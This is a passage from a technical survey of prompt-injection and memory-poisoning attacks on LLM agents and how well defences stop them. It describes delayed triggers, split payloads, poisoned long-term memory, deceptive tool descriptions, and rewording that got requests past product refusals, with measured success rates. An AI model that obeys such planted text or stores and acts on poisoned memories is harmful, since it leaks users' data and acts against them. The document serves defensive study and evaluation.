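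Thirty trials give only a rough estimate, so the true rate for the product measured at 43% could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 61%. Several products also ran on small models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. The plain command is a weak comparison too, since Nasr and colleagues used searches to find immediate attacks that broke most defended agents. Szczepaniak and colleagues accept that a better immediate attack could narrow the gap.

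### How detectors and a trained model did

Szczepaniak and colleagues tested defences on a different agent, running on Llama 3.3 70B, with 2,002 attack pairs. They recorded everything the agent read and ran each detector on the records afterwards. If a detector flagged any tool return in a run, they counted the attack as blocked. This method gives a fair estimate of how many attacks remain, but it can't show how many ordinary tasks the detector would have spoiled.

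Two of the detectors, Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard, analyse the text itself. PIShield analyses the internal activity of a separate language model as that model processes the text. The table shows each detector as released and after retraining on explosive prompts, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. Without a defence, 34.3% of explosive prompts succeeded.

| Detector | Caught in ordinary documents, as released | Attacks still succeeding, as released | Caught in ordinary documents, retrained | Attacks still succeeding, retrained |
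|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7% | 22.7% | 87.8% | 7.5% |
| PIGuard | 40.5% | 31.7% | 89.5% | 8.1% |
| PIShield | 13.4% | 9.7% | 99.2% | 29.2% |

Results on documents did not predict results on an agent. PIShield as released looked weakest on documents but allowed the fewest successful attacks on the agent. PIGuard as released flagged only 1.2% of the tool returns that carried a payload. The documents were mostly short prose, while the tool returns were often longer records in a data format. Szczepaniak and colleagues consider the retrained PIShield's result on the agent unreliable because they retrained it on much shorter text than it had to process there.

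Retraining Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard without changing their design cut the attacks that got past them by at least two thirds. This means much of their original weakness came from their training data. Retraining also caused false alarms. At their default thresholds, the fully retrained versions flagged 47% and 39% of harmless Wikipedia passages, even though their harmless training text included Wikipedia.

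Meta-SecAlign, the only trained model in the comparison, stopped every plain command and every explosive prompt that would have acted at the first turn. However, 11.8% of explosive prompts still succeeded, all at the second turn. The undefended model's rate across both turns was 27.5%, which differs from its rate in the detector comparison because this test included runs that the detector comparison left out. At the second turn alone, Meta-SecAlign reduced attack success from 17.1% to 11.8%, a much smaller improvement than at the first.

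Szczepaniak and colleagues say this happens because the payload is by then part of the conversation history, while the newest message comes from the real user. They trained the model further on 1,200 examples with this two-turn form, leaving out "thanks" and a few other triggers to test whether the training would generalize to them. Attack success fell only to 9.6%, and longer training raised it slightly.

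### DeFuse and its limits

Szczepaniak and colleagues built DeFuse to detect explosive prompts. It slides a 15-word window along the text in steps of five words, turns each window into a list of numbers and scores it with a simple classifier. The highest score becomes the score for the whole document, so the rest of a long email can't lower the score of a short payload. They trained it on 7,844 samples, half real emails from the energy company Enron and half explosive prompts from their generator. DeFuse takes about 1.2 milliseconds per document on a laptop.

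DeFuse cut attack success from 34.3% to 3.0% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. At the 1% target, 25.8% of attacks still succeeded. DeFuse gave about 4.5% of harmless tool returns almost the highest possible score, so no threshold produced a false-alarm rate near 1%. The closest stricter setting flagged 0.1% of harmless returns and missed most attacks. A 5% rate is high for an agent because, if the errors were independent, about 64% of tasks with twenty harmless tool returns would have at least one false alarm.

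Long documents make this worse because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of windows, as it does with the number of tool returns. A 2,000-word document with a payload inserted has 402 windows, so even a 1% chance of a false alarm per window gives about a 98% chance of at least one in the document. To keep the document's chance at 5%, DeFuse could wrongly flag only about one window in 7,800. When Szczepaniak and colleagues set the threshold on emails and kept it for full-length texts, DeFuse flagged 46% of harmless Wikipedia articles and 84% of harmless government reports. It still scored most documents with a payload higher than harmless ones of the same length, so thresholds that depend on length could recover much of the lost accuracy.

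DeFuse looks for the wording of a condition, but Szczepaniak and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who rewrites the condition to avoid detection. It caught 88% of attacks built entirely from parts it had not seen in training, at a false-alarm rate of 4.7%. But those attacks came from the same kind of generator as the training attacks, and nobody had optimised them against the detector. The 3.0% figure is therefore a result for fixed attacks, like the low rates many other detectors had before adaptive testing.

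### Attacks that spread over several steps

A delayed attack doesn't need an explicit condition. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blocking at the Boundary*, describe staged attacks, in which the attacker's text affects one step, that step affects another, and the agent still finishes the user's work. In their example, an agent handles refunds for a shop. Normally it pays two refunds and notes that a third customer has already received one. In the attacked run, a tool return contains a notice claiming that the earlier refund never reached the customer. The agent checks the order, amount and payee against genuine records, finds that they match, and three steps later pays $3,612.59 again. It lists the payment in its final report.

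Liu and colleagues collected 479 attacks of this kind on Claude Code and Codex, keeping only those that worked. The collection therefore shows that such attacks are possible, but not how often they succeed.

A payload can also arrive in pieces. *The Devil is in the Context* analyses an attack on the coding agent Devin that used two web pages. The first page contained instructions to make the agent's files available on a local server and visit the second page, which contained instructions to open that server to the internet. A filter that checks each page separately never checks the two sets of instructions together.

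*Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested malicious instructions divided into two incomplete fragments on seven models with email, GitHub and Slack tools. An automated search improved the attack against each model. The attack succeeded in 61.4% of cases on average, compared with 32.8% when a similar search kept the instruction whole. When the fragments arrived in separate tool returns, the rate was 40.7% or 47.6%, depending on how much other text surrounded them. This version never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna, but it succeeded against Ministral 3 14B in 96.3% of cases when there was more surrounding text. The paper did not test filters, so it remains an inference that a filter judging each page separately could miss a divided instruction.

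The final request can also be unrelated to the one that brought in the attacker's text. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that lie dormant in the session's history, or in memory and reusable skills, which can outlast the session. It points out that the later request may involve no malicious tool return, so a monitor that starts afresh with each request would have nothing to detect. Besides dormant instructions, the paper tested planting false information that the agent stores and later relies on, which was the most successful strategy overall.

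### Measurements of other defences

Two sets of tests cover more kinds of defence, but neither repeats the explosive-prompts experiment. *The Devil is in the Context* used 40 new AgentDojo cases, each of which attached a condition to a false value or misleading answer that fitted the user's topic. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, which had resisted all 40 original attacks. Ma and colleagues tested ROPE and other defences on AgentLAB, a benchmark that spreads an attacker's goal over the user's inbox, calendar and files, with harmless-looking explanations in between.

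| Defence | Conditional cases | Staged attacks, GPT-4o-mini | Staged attacks, Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| PromptArmor (filter) | 7.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Meta-SecAlign (trained model) | 17.5% | not tested | not tested |
| CaMeL (isolation and labels) | 2.5% | not tested | not tested |
| ROPE (origin check) | not tested | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent (action rules) | not tested | 8.7% | 15.1% |
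| MELON (rerun of the agent) | 20.0% | 0.4% or less | 0.4% or less |

Each of the 40 conditional cases counts for 2.5 percentage points, so CaMeL failed once and MELON differed from no defence by one case. The cases also combine a condition with other changes, so the effect of the condition alone cannot be separated out. Under attack, the agent completed 90% of the user's tasks with PromptArmor but only 27.5% with CaMeL. In the staged tests, it completed 41% to 47% of tasks under attack with ROPE and 14% to 27% with MELON.

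MELON's two results make sense because it blocks a call only if the call also appears when the agent runs with a substitute request. A staged payload can still influence the substitute run, so the malicious call appears in both runs and MELON blocks it. If the payload depends on what the user says, the substitute request may not trigger it. The call then appears only in the real run, and MELON lets it through.

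Liu and colleagues tested a monitor that examines each pending action together with everything the agent has read. For each part of the action, a model quotes the text that supplied the value and the text that led to the decision, and code checks that the quoted passages exist. The monitor blocks the action if text that an attacker could have written affected it in a way the task doesn't justify, and also either steers the agent or conflicts with other evidence. With Claude Sonnet 5, the monitor caught about 86% of the actions that advanced an attack and wrongly blocked 6% to 8% of the others. The best earlier monitor they tried with the same model caught 44% to 47% and wrongly blocked 16% to 33%.

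These results come from recorded runs, so they don't show whether an agent would have completed its task after a block.

### What each defence should do when the user says "thanks"

Only the Meta-SecAlign experiment above tests any of these defences on the courier's two-turn attack, so what follows is reasoning from how the defences work.

**Marking.** If the harness keeps the marked email in the history, the marks and the developer's warning are still there at the second turn. The model can still read the instruction, so marking should make the attack less likely to succeed, but doesn't rule it out. The marks could disappear if the harness replaces a long history with a summary.

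Meta-SecAlign's remaining failures closely resemble the courier's attack because they all happened after a harmless message from the user. SecPO trains on stronger attacks, but its examples also put the request and the injection in a single turn, so it may have a similar gap. Only a test with delayed triggers would show whether it does.

**The dual-LLM pattern** should stop the payslip from being forwarded. The privileged model receives only the user's request and the names of variables, so its history contains no instruction for "thanks" to trigger. The quarantined model does read the courier's line, but it has no tools. However, chat software usually gives a model its earlier answers when the user writes again. If the developer includes the text of the email summary, and the quarantined model copied the courier's line into it, the line reaches the privileged model on the next turn. A plan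 fixed in advance has the same limit, because the second message needs a new plan, which is safe only if the planner's history still contains no injected instructions.

FIDES labels a planner's context untrusted once the planner has read the courier's notice. If the software keeps the labels when the user sends a new message, the forwarding call would fail on a later turn just as it would have on the first. ROPE should also refuse the call, because the outside address appears only in the courier's email and "thanks" doesn't authorise it. Ma and colleagues make the same argument about their staged attacks, where delay changes when the agent reads something but not where a value came from.

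The result of an action check depends on which request the monitor uses. A policy written for "thanks" would not need to allow any email, so it would block the payslip. The call could pass if the monitor carries over permissions from an earlier turn, when the user let the assistant email anyone. AttriGuard should catch the attack if its rerun keeps the word "thanks" and rewrites both old and new tool returns. Zhang and colleagues also check which source the call depends on just before the agent acts.

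The refund attack would be harder for several of these defences to stop. It contains no condition for a detector to find, and the order, amount and payee all match genuine records, so an origin check of those values alone could allow the payment. A rule that the decision itself must come from a trusted context would block the payment, but it would also block any legitimate refund the agent still had to make after reading the false notice.

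## Whether defences cover memory that was poisoned in an earlier session

A dormant instruction in the conversation history disappears when the user starts a new session. An attack can last much longer if the agent copies the attacker's text into long-term memory, which persists between sessions. Suppose the courier's notice lists a new email address for the payroll office but contains no instruction. The mailbox assistant saves the address as a contact detail. A month later, the user asks it to send a tax form to payroll, and the form goes to the attacker. The courier's email is no longer in the prompt by then, so a check on that day's tool returns would find nothing.

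### How a stored note loses its origin

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe memory as two operations around each session. Before session $t$, the software searches the memory $M_{t-1}$ for entries relevant to the user's request $x_t$ and adds the result $c_t$ to the prompt. After the session, it updates the memory using $\tau_t$, the record of what happened:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t).$$

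The record mixes the user's request, the agent's messages and the tool returns. The update $U$ may extract facts from it, merge them with older entries or reword them. The courier's line can therefore become "Payroll's address is...", with no mention of who supplied it.

The note may also appear in a more trusted part of the context than the email did. HERMES, an open-source agent, copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. A model trained to distrust tool returns would then read the courier's claim alongside the developer's instructions. The dual-LLM pattern has a similar gap if the developer loads memory into the privileged model's prompt. Labels help only if they are saved with the note, and Ouyang and Hou (2026) point out in *MemLineage* that FIDES does not keep its labels when an agent saves a derived note.

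### The four write channels

The systematic study *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, June 2026) identified four channels through which agents write to long-term memory.

| Channel | What starts the write | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A command to save something | A web page tells the agent to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication |
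| Standing policy | A general rule in the system prompt, such as to save important information | A network guide describes entering a password on the attacker's site as standard procedure, and the agent saves this as policy |
| Compaction | The history gets too long or the session ends, so the model summarises it | A document repeats in several wordings that two-factor authentication is optional, and the claim ends up in the summary |
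| Experience to procedure | The agent completes a new kind of task and saves the steps as a reusable skill | A file describes a successful software setup that included a download from the attacker's server, and the skill repeats the download |

In the first channel, the attacker's text determines what the agent stores. In the other three, the model selects what to keep, so the attacker only has to make the text seem useful. An attacker can also trigger compaction with a document long enough to fill the available space.

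Skills are riskier than stored facts because the agent follows them as instructions, while facts only inform its decisions. HERMES also revises its skills after using them and treats any step that ran without an error as validated. Later steps can come to depend on the attacker's download, which makes it harder to remove.

### Payloads that read like ordinary facts

Dash and colleagues distinguish strong-signal payloads, which contain visible signs of an attack, from weak-signal payloads, which read like legitimate content. Visible signs include the phrase "Remember for future sessions" and conditions such as "if the user says yes". The false network procedure and the courier's new address for payroll contain no such signs.

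Dash and colleagues' benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 attacks. In each one, an agent carries out a task that involves the attacker's text, and a model then checks whether the payload or a paraphrase of it is in memory. A related request in a new session then tests whether the stored entry changes what the agent does. They tested HERMES and OpenClaw, another open-source agent, both running on GPT-OSS-120B.

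MPBench's "attack success rate" counts only successful writes. It averaged 34.25% on OpenClaw and 66.67% on HERMES, which gives the paper's overall figure of 50.46%. The second measure, "retrieval success rate", is the share of successfully written payloads that affected the later session, and its overall average was 41.05%. Multiplying the two for each type of attack gives the share of all attempts that worked from start to finish:

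| Attack | OpenClaw, stored | OpenClaw, stored and used | HERMES, stored | HERMES, stored and used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for the user's reply | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| False fact | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
| False record of a past task | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
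| Malicious step in a skill | no such channel | no such channel | 58.3% | 36.0% |
| Average | 34.3% | 5.3% | 66.7% | 42.7% |

The complete attack worked about eight times as often on HERMES as on OpenClaw, although HERMES stored only about twice as many payloads. OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the model calls a search tool, while HERMES loads it automatically. HERMES also saves information more freely and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. The features that help it remember useful information also make it easier to poison.

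These rates come from one model. In the email, Slack and web cases, Dash and colleagues also put the payload next to the user's request, in a block marked as untrusted. In real use, the agent would instead fetch it with a tool.

### Which filters missed which payloads

Dash and colleagues ran four existing injection filters on MPBench. DataFilter and CommandSans try to remove injected instructions from text. PromptArmor used a 70-billion-parameter model in this test.

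| Filter | Caught, visible signs | Caught, ordinary-looking | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| PIGuard, retrained on memory attacks | 48.3% | 46.7% | 5.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |

All four did worse on ordinary-looking payloads. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural and does not come from the training data. The PIGuard result only partly supports them, since retraining more than doubled its detection of these payloads. But the retrained PIGuard still missed over half of them, and some could not be caught from wording alone. For example, the line about payroll's new address would be harmless if the payroll office had written it.

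*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) reports an even larger gap for an attack called GhostWriter. In each of the paper's 16 scenarios, an email or calendar invitation carried the payload, such as a false claim that a colleague's address had changed. Each scenario had a directive version, written as an order, and a descriptive version, written as a fact or polite request. PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4-mini, caught 85% of the directive payloads and 6% of the descriptive ones.

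Torres and colleagues tested the attack on five memory systems and four models, starting each test with the memory of a simulated working week. The agents stored about 98% of the payloads, and about 60% later changed the agent's behaviour. An attacker can make retrieval more likely without access to the agent by grouping a public collection of emails by topic and rewording the payload until it resembles messages on the topic the user is likely to raise.

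### When an agent acts on a stored payload

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) study what they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which a document makes an assistant save a false memory about its user, such as that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain server. They paired documents with 700 attack goals of this kind and used one model to improve a reusable payload with feedback from another. They then measured the writing, retrieval and use of these memories separately on six models.

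When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% of the false memories for the 200 goals that involved an agent's actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%. The difference was much smaller once a false memory was in the prompt. On tasks related to the memory, GPT-5.5 acted on it 79% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 60% of the time. A model that rarely stores false memories may therefore still act on one that is already in its prompt.

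From start to finish, the attack succeeded on 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model, and on at most 5% of unrelated ones. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of three commercial assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored 24 of the false memories and Kimi stored 22, but the researchers had picked attacks that already worked in their tests.

Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, attacked OpenClaw and Claude Code, running both on DeepSeek and Qwen models. They placed requests to remember a rule inside quiz questions and wrote the requests as if they came from the user. One rule was to invite an outside account to every calendar event the agent created. OpenClaw stored 73.7% of the rules and Claude Code stored 66.9%. In later sessions with a poisoned memory, OpenClaw followed the rule 55.5% of the time and Claude Code followed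 it 81.7% of the time.

Ordinary use did not reliably weaken the attack. After five harmless question-answering sessions, Claude Code still followed the calendar rule in 93.3% of trials, down from 96.7%. OpenClaw's rate for an email rule fell from 36.7% to 10.0%.

A long harmless history can have a stronger effect. Yang and colleagues put one payload into a tool return and tested GPT-5.6 Luna on later tasks with five memory systems. After they optimised the payload for each system, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 9% to 46% of later tasks within the same domain. In a separate test that mixed domains and began with about 50 harmless conversations in memory, the highest rate for any memory system was 5.3%, but the attack still worked at least once in 45.2% of runs with that system.

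### Checking before the write

A check at this point can keep the payload out of every later session. Torres and colleagues' defence, AM-Sentry, has a model score each proposed entry, after which code decides whether to save it. The middle of its three policies calculates a vulnerability score

$$V = t(1-o),$$

where $t$ depends on the type of entry and $o$ on how far its source can be identified and trusted. An instruction has $t=1$, a contact detail has $t=0.1$, and an untrusted email has $o=0.2$. The policy rejects an entry if $V$ is at least 0.6. An instruction from the courier would score 0.8 and fail, but the false payroll address would score only 0.08. In fact, no contact detail can score above 0.1, so this rule can never block one, whatever its source.

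Under the strictest policy, the judge model instead checks whether an entry could change the agent's behaviour, for example by redirecting messages. This policy cut the storage rate for descriptive payloads to an average of 15% across three models. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B as judge, agents still stored 77% of them.

Instructions in the prompt require fewer resources. Pulipaka and colleagues used an optimisation program to write a warning against saving memories from outside documents. On Kimi K2.6, the warning reduced the write rate for false memories about behaviour from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an attacker who adapted to it raised the rate to 64.6%. Combining a simpler warning with spotlighting kept the write rate under adaptive attack at or below 3% on four of the six models, but on DeepSeek V4-Pro, 56.4% of the false memories were still saved.

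*MemPoison* (2026) argues that filtering entries as they are written to memory can stop openly malicious content, but not entries that do harm only in combination or when a later event triggers them. For instance, one email might say that a new company handles payroll, and another might give that company's address. Blocking every plausible statement like these would make the memory useless.

### Checking at retrieval

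When the agent retrieves a memory, a check can compare it with the user's current request and with other memories. AM-Sentry uses a model to drop memories that are irrelevant, contain directives, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. Combined with the strictest write policy, this reduced the success rate of GhostWriter attacks to below 12% on three models and to 20% on Llama. The agents lost little utility on Torres and colleagues' own test of office tasks, but the researchers did not test AM-Sentry against an adaptive attacker.

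The form in which a memory system returns information also matters. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the memory system Graphiti stored the payload word for word, but its search returned only extracted facts, without the payload. Across all runs with unoptimised payloads, Graphiti returned some of the attacker's text in 33% of later tasks, compared with 90% for A-MEM, which searches whole notes.

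Deleting the original entry may not remove every copy of the payload. An agent that retrieves the payload can write it into new entries, or the memory system can merge it into old ones. With A-MEM and an optimised payload, about 63% of the sessions that retrieved the attacker's text retrieved at least one such copy.

### Checking when a recalled note affects an action

A check at the point of action has to determine whether a stored note influenced the call. Huang and colleagues tried leaving this to the agent, with a reminder before and after the user's request not to save rules from outside sources and to ask before disclosing information because of a stored rule. In the calendar tests, Claude Code saved rules from PDFs 6.7% of the time with the reminder, down from 83.3% without it. But once the rule was in memory, the agent followed it 96.7% of the time with or without the reminder. One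 likely reason is that the stored rule looked like the user's own preference.

A monitor outside the model can check for a memory lookup followed by an outgoing message. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) shows two problems with this. First, if the software loads memory automatically, as HERMES does, the tool-call log contains no lookup. Developers can fix this by logging each retrieval as a separate event.

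The second problem is that harmless tasks follow the same pattern, because looking up a contact and then writing to them is a normal use of memory. In tests with 13 models, the check flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions. When it also looked at the recipient, it still flagged 45% of legitimate business emails to outside addresses.

CapLite's rule about recipients avoids this problem, but it would make the user confirm correct addresses stored in memory as well as false ones. To treat the two differently, the monitor needs a record of where each memory entry came from.

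### What a label on a stored entry would need to record

*MemLineage* describes a detailed version of such a label. Each entry records:

- who wrote it;
- fingerprints of the source data and of the prompt at the time of writing;
- a trust level;
- the earlier entries it came from, with an estimate of how much each contributed;
- the time of writing and a cryptographic signature.

The links to earlier entries matter because a signature proves only who wrote the entry. If the assistant summarises the courier's email and saves the summary, the signature is genuine and names the assistant. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) records which agent created each memory, the protocol it used, a trust score and a history of changes. Those fields would help find everything one compromised agent wrote, but they would also name the assistant as this summary's creator.

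Ouyang and Hou number the trust levels from 0, for trusted text, to 3, for outside text. A derived entry $c$ takes the worst level among the entries that strongly influenced it:

$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p \in P_c} \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau]\,\text{trust}(p).$$

Here $P_c$ is the set of entries in the prompt when the agent wrote $c$, $w(p,c)$ is the estimated influence of entry $p$ on $c$, and $\tau$ is a threshold. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the influence exceeds $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The payroll note would inherit level 3 from the courier's email, and code would block any sensitive call that took its recipient from the note. The code could also substitute an address from a trusted contact list, so that the user's task still succeeds.

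The weak point is estimating influence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, notes that harmful influence can survive rewording, so matching exact text is not enough. The safest estimate counts everything in the prompt as a full influence, while a more selective one can miss a link, as Sightline can. Suppose the estimated influence is 0.9 at the first summary and falls by 30% with each further one. At the fifth it is

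$$0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22,$$

so a threshold of 0.3 would drop the label. By default, *MemLineage* then treats the entry as trusted, although developers can reverse this at the cost of more false alarms.

Little evidence yet shows that these labels work. In scripted simulations of three memory attacks, all three succeeded without a defence, two succeeded with signatures alone, and none succeeded with *MemLineage*. Those simulations used the safest estimate and attacks that did not adapt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists records of where stored data came from among the most reliable controls, but bases this on an analysis of attack paths, not a test of such labels.

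Ouyang and Hou also ran a test with real models, where an agent summarised an outside document in one session and recalled the summary in the next. GPT-5.3-Codex made the attacker's call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with *MemLineage*. With so few trials, the true rate with the defence could be as high as about 16%.

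## Which entry points need a check, including messages between agents

A payload in memory must first reach the agent by another route, such as an email or a web page. These routes differ in who can write to them and how much a check can inspect.

| Entry point | Who can write there | What a check there sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turn | The user, and anyone whose text the user pastes | The request | Everything the agent reads afterwards |
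| Retrieved document | Anyone who can publish a page, send an email or edit a shared file | The passages the search returned | False facts, and instructions divided between documents |
| Tool return | The tool's operator, and anyone whose data the tool passes on | The result of one call | A harmful step that looks like part of the task |
| Tool description | The tool's supplier | Text the agent loads before the task | A condition that looks useful until something sets it off |
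| Another agent's message | The sending agent, and indirectly anyone whose text it has read | A report or a request | Who first wrote the content |

### The user turn

A check at the user turn runs before the agent has opened anything. The request to the mailbox assistant is word for word the same whether or not the courier's notice contains a payload, so for any given request

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{attack}) = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no attack}).$$

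A better detector would not change this, because the text that differs between the two cases has not arrived yet. The check still helps when the payload is in the request itself, such as in text the user pasted.

Developers also need to verify that the user sent the request. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attack on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, that the security company Manifold Security published in July 2026. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but its code did not check whether the click was real. Any other browser extension could forge a click with six lines of code and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", this happened silently. The attack came in through the user turn, where the missing check was authentication. A text filter would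 have found nothing wrong, because Anthropic had written the task.

Other products have the same exposure. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers showed a single extension could hijack AI features in five browser products, and that some of their demonstrations could access files and sensors. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that researchers tested seven AI browsers and found four vulnerable to attacks that trick the agent into handing over personal data.

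### Files, filenames and terminal output

Tool returns include more than documents. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that type one shell command per turn. Their benchmark has 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and deploying software, and 56 attack scenarios. They planted payloads in file contents, filenames, configuration files, terminal output and archives. An agent can hardly avoid these places, because listing a folder displays its filenames and running a program prints its output.

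Across 19 models and 26,220 runs without a defence, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. Newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-5 followed the payload in 26.3% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 12.6%, and the small GPT-5 Nano in 8.4%. GPT-5 often treated the payload as a step the task required, and it completed the user's work in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user would have had little reason to suspect an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but a cost limit cut its runs short. The true rates may be higher, because GPT-4o-mini missed 24 of the 60 successful attacks that human reviewers found in a sample with many disputed cases.

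Nguyen and colleagues logged what kind of surface each input to the agents came from. Their tables give results by model, task and defence but not by surface, so they do not show which of the five surfaces is the most dangerous.

They also compared defences on five models, using 20 attacks and up to 10 tasks on which agents had been especially vulnerable:

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
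| Llama Guard checks each tool return | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard checks each tool return | 43.8% |
| A model rewrites each tool return as neutral information | 41.9% |
| Markers around each tool return, with a warning | 25.7% |
| Prompt hardening | 14.3% |

Prompt hardening means putting the user's task in brackets, telling the model to follow only the text inside them, and repeating a reminder after every tool return. With prompt hardening, task completion under attack rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B.

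This comparison is weak evidence against filters in general. Llama Guard and Qwen Guard are general safety models, not detectors trained on tool returns. The prompt-based defences also ran on only seven of the ten tasks for four of the five models. The attacks were fixed, whereas Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search usually beat a similar defence that repeats the user's request.

Rules about actions did no better in this setting. Nguyen and colleagues adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to shell commands, and neither adaptation measurably reduced attack success. With Progent, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. These results apply only to the adaptations, which may have had the same difficulty as Argus in inferring the user's intent from low-level commands. Meta-SecAlign did reduce attack success, from 25.8% to 11.5% on an 8-billion-parameter model and from 29.6%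 to 7.8% on a 70-billion-parameter one.

The software around the model also affects whether attacks succeed. When the researchers replayed 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex, which give the model structured tools, only 22.4% still worked.

### The same payload in three places

*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the entry point directly. In its setting, a coding agent works on one part of a program and connects to a backend service that another team controls. That team can legitimately report errors in its service, but it has no authority over the files and passwords on the agent's machine. An attacker who controls the service can put a payload in an error message and present it as a recovery step.

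Fu and colleagues put the same text in three places and made sure the agent read it each time. The payloads were instructions to collect account information, send out an access key or change a file's permissions.

| Where the payload appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging document written in advance | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log related to the current failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
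| An error message in reply to the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Each figure comes from 45 runs. A filter that checks only the text would return the same result in all three places, even though the payload was at least ten times as likely to work in the error message as in the document. A single detection threshold for all sources will therefore be too lenient for error messages or too strict for documents.

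Fu and colleagues tested ten attacks across five models and four programming languages, and the attacks succeeded in 94.8% of 3,000 runs. Attacks succeeded less often on two commercial products, at 61.3% on Codex running GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% on Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5. Both products refused every request that openly asked to change file permissions. When the researchers reworded the request in the language of diagnostics and repair, it succeeded in 46.7% of runs on Codex and 40.0% on Claude Code, so part of the resistance depended on the wording.

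A general warning in the prompt that tool output may be unsafe left attack success at 66.0% for GPT-5.4-mini and 94.7% for Sonnet 4.5. A strict prompt policy against sensitive actions cut it to 11.3% and 6.0%, but the agents then completed only 20.7% and 60.7% of comparable legitimate requests. Changing a file's permissions can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it, so a policy based only on the action will block some legitimate requests or allow some attacks. Fu and colleagues suggest checking whether the source of the feedback has authority over what the agent is about to change, but they have not built such a check.

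### Tool descriptions

The Model Context Protocol is a standard that lets agents use tools on other people's servers. Outside suppliers write the descriptions of these tools. A check could inspect each description once, when somebody installs the tool.

*SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that gets past such an inspection. The attacker disguises a malicious tool as a translation utility for corrupted text, with a description instructing the agent to use it when a decoding error appears. The attacker then plants a garbled string in a source that a harmless tool is likely to return, such as a web page. Separate checks of the description and the page would find only a plausible utility and a garbled string. In another version, the attacker presents the tool as a way to resolve conflicts, and any contradiction between tool returns can trigger its use.

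A simple version of the attack usually failed in tasks with many tool calls. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the agent almost never chose the malicious tool. But when Zhou and colleagues inserted "Given the corrupted text" at the start of the model's reasoning, the agent chose the tool about 90% of the time. They concluded that the model had to mention the error in its reasoning before acting on it, so they searched for a string that makes the model produce such a phrase by itself. With that string, the agent called the malicious tool 75% of the time, averaged over seven kinds of task and every point at which the string could first appear. The string also remained effective against much stronger models, including GPT-5.5.

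Zhou and colleagues tried several defences:

- **An auditor that reads tool descriptions**, running on GPT-4o, caught all the descriptions that contained conventional injections and flagged no harmless ones. It missed every SEAL description.
- **SecAlign** lowered the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B by only 1.9 percentage points for the garbled-string version and 11.5 for the other.
- **A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning**, running on GPT-5, missed at least two thirds of the successful garbled-string attacks in each kind of task. In one kind of task it also flagged half of the harmless runs.

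The auditor is still worth having against crude attacks, since running it once per tool takes little compute. Fixing the list of permitted tools at the start of the task looks more promising against SEAL. The mailbox assistant's request gives no reason to permit a decoder, however sensible its description sounds.

### How a payload moves from one agent to another

Suppose a developer splits the mailbox assistant into three agents. A supervisor talks to the user, a reader opens the mailbox, and a sender can send email.

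1. The reader opens the courier's notice, which arrives as a tool return.
2. The reader cannot send anything, so it reports to the supervisor that someone needs to forward the payroll message to an outside address.
3. The supervisor includes this in its instructions to the sender.
4. The sender forwards the payslip.

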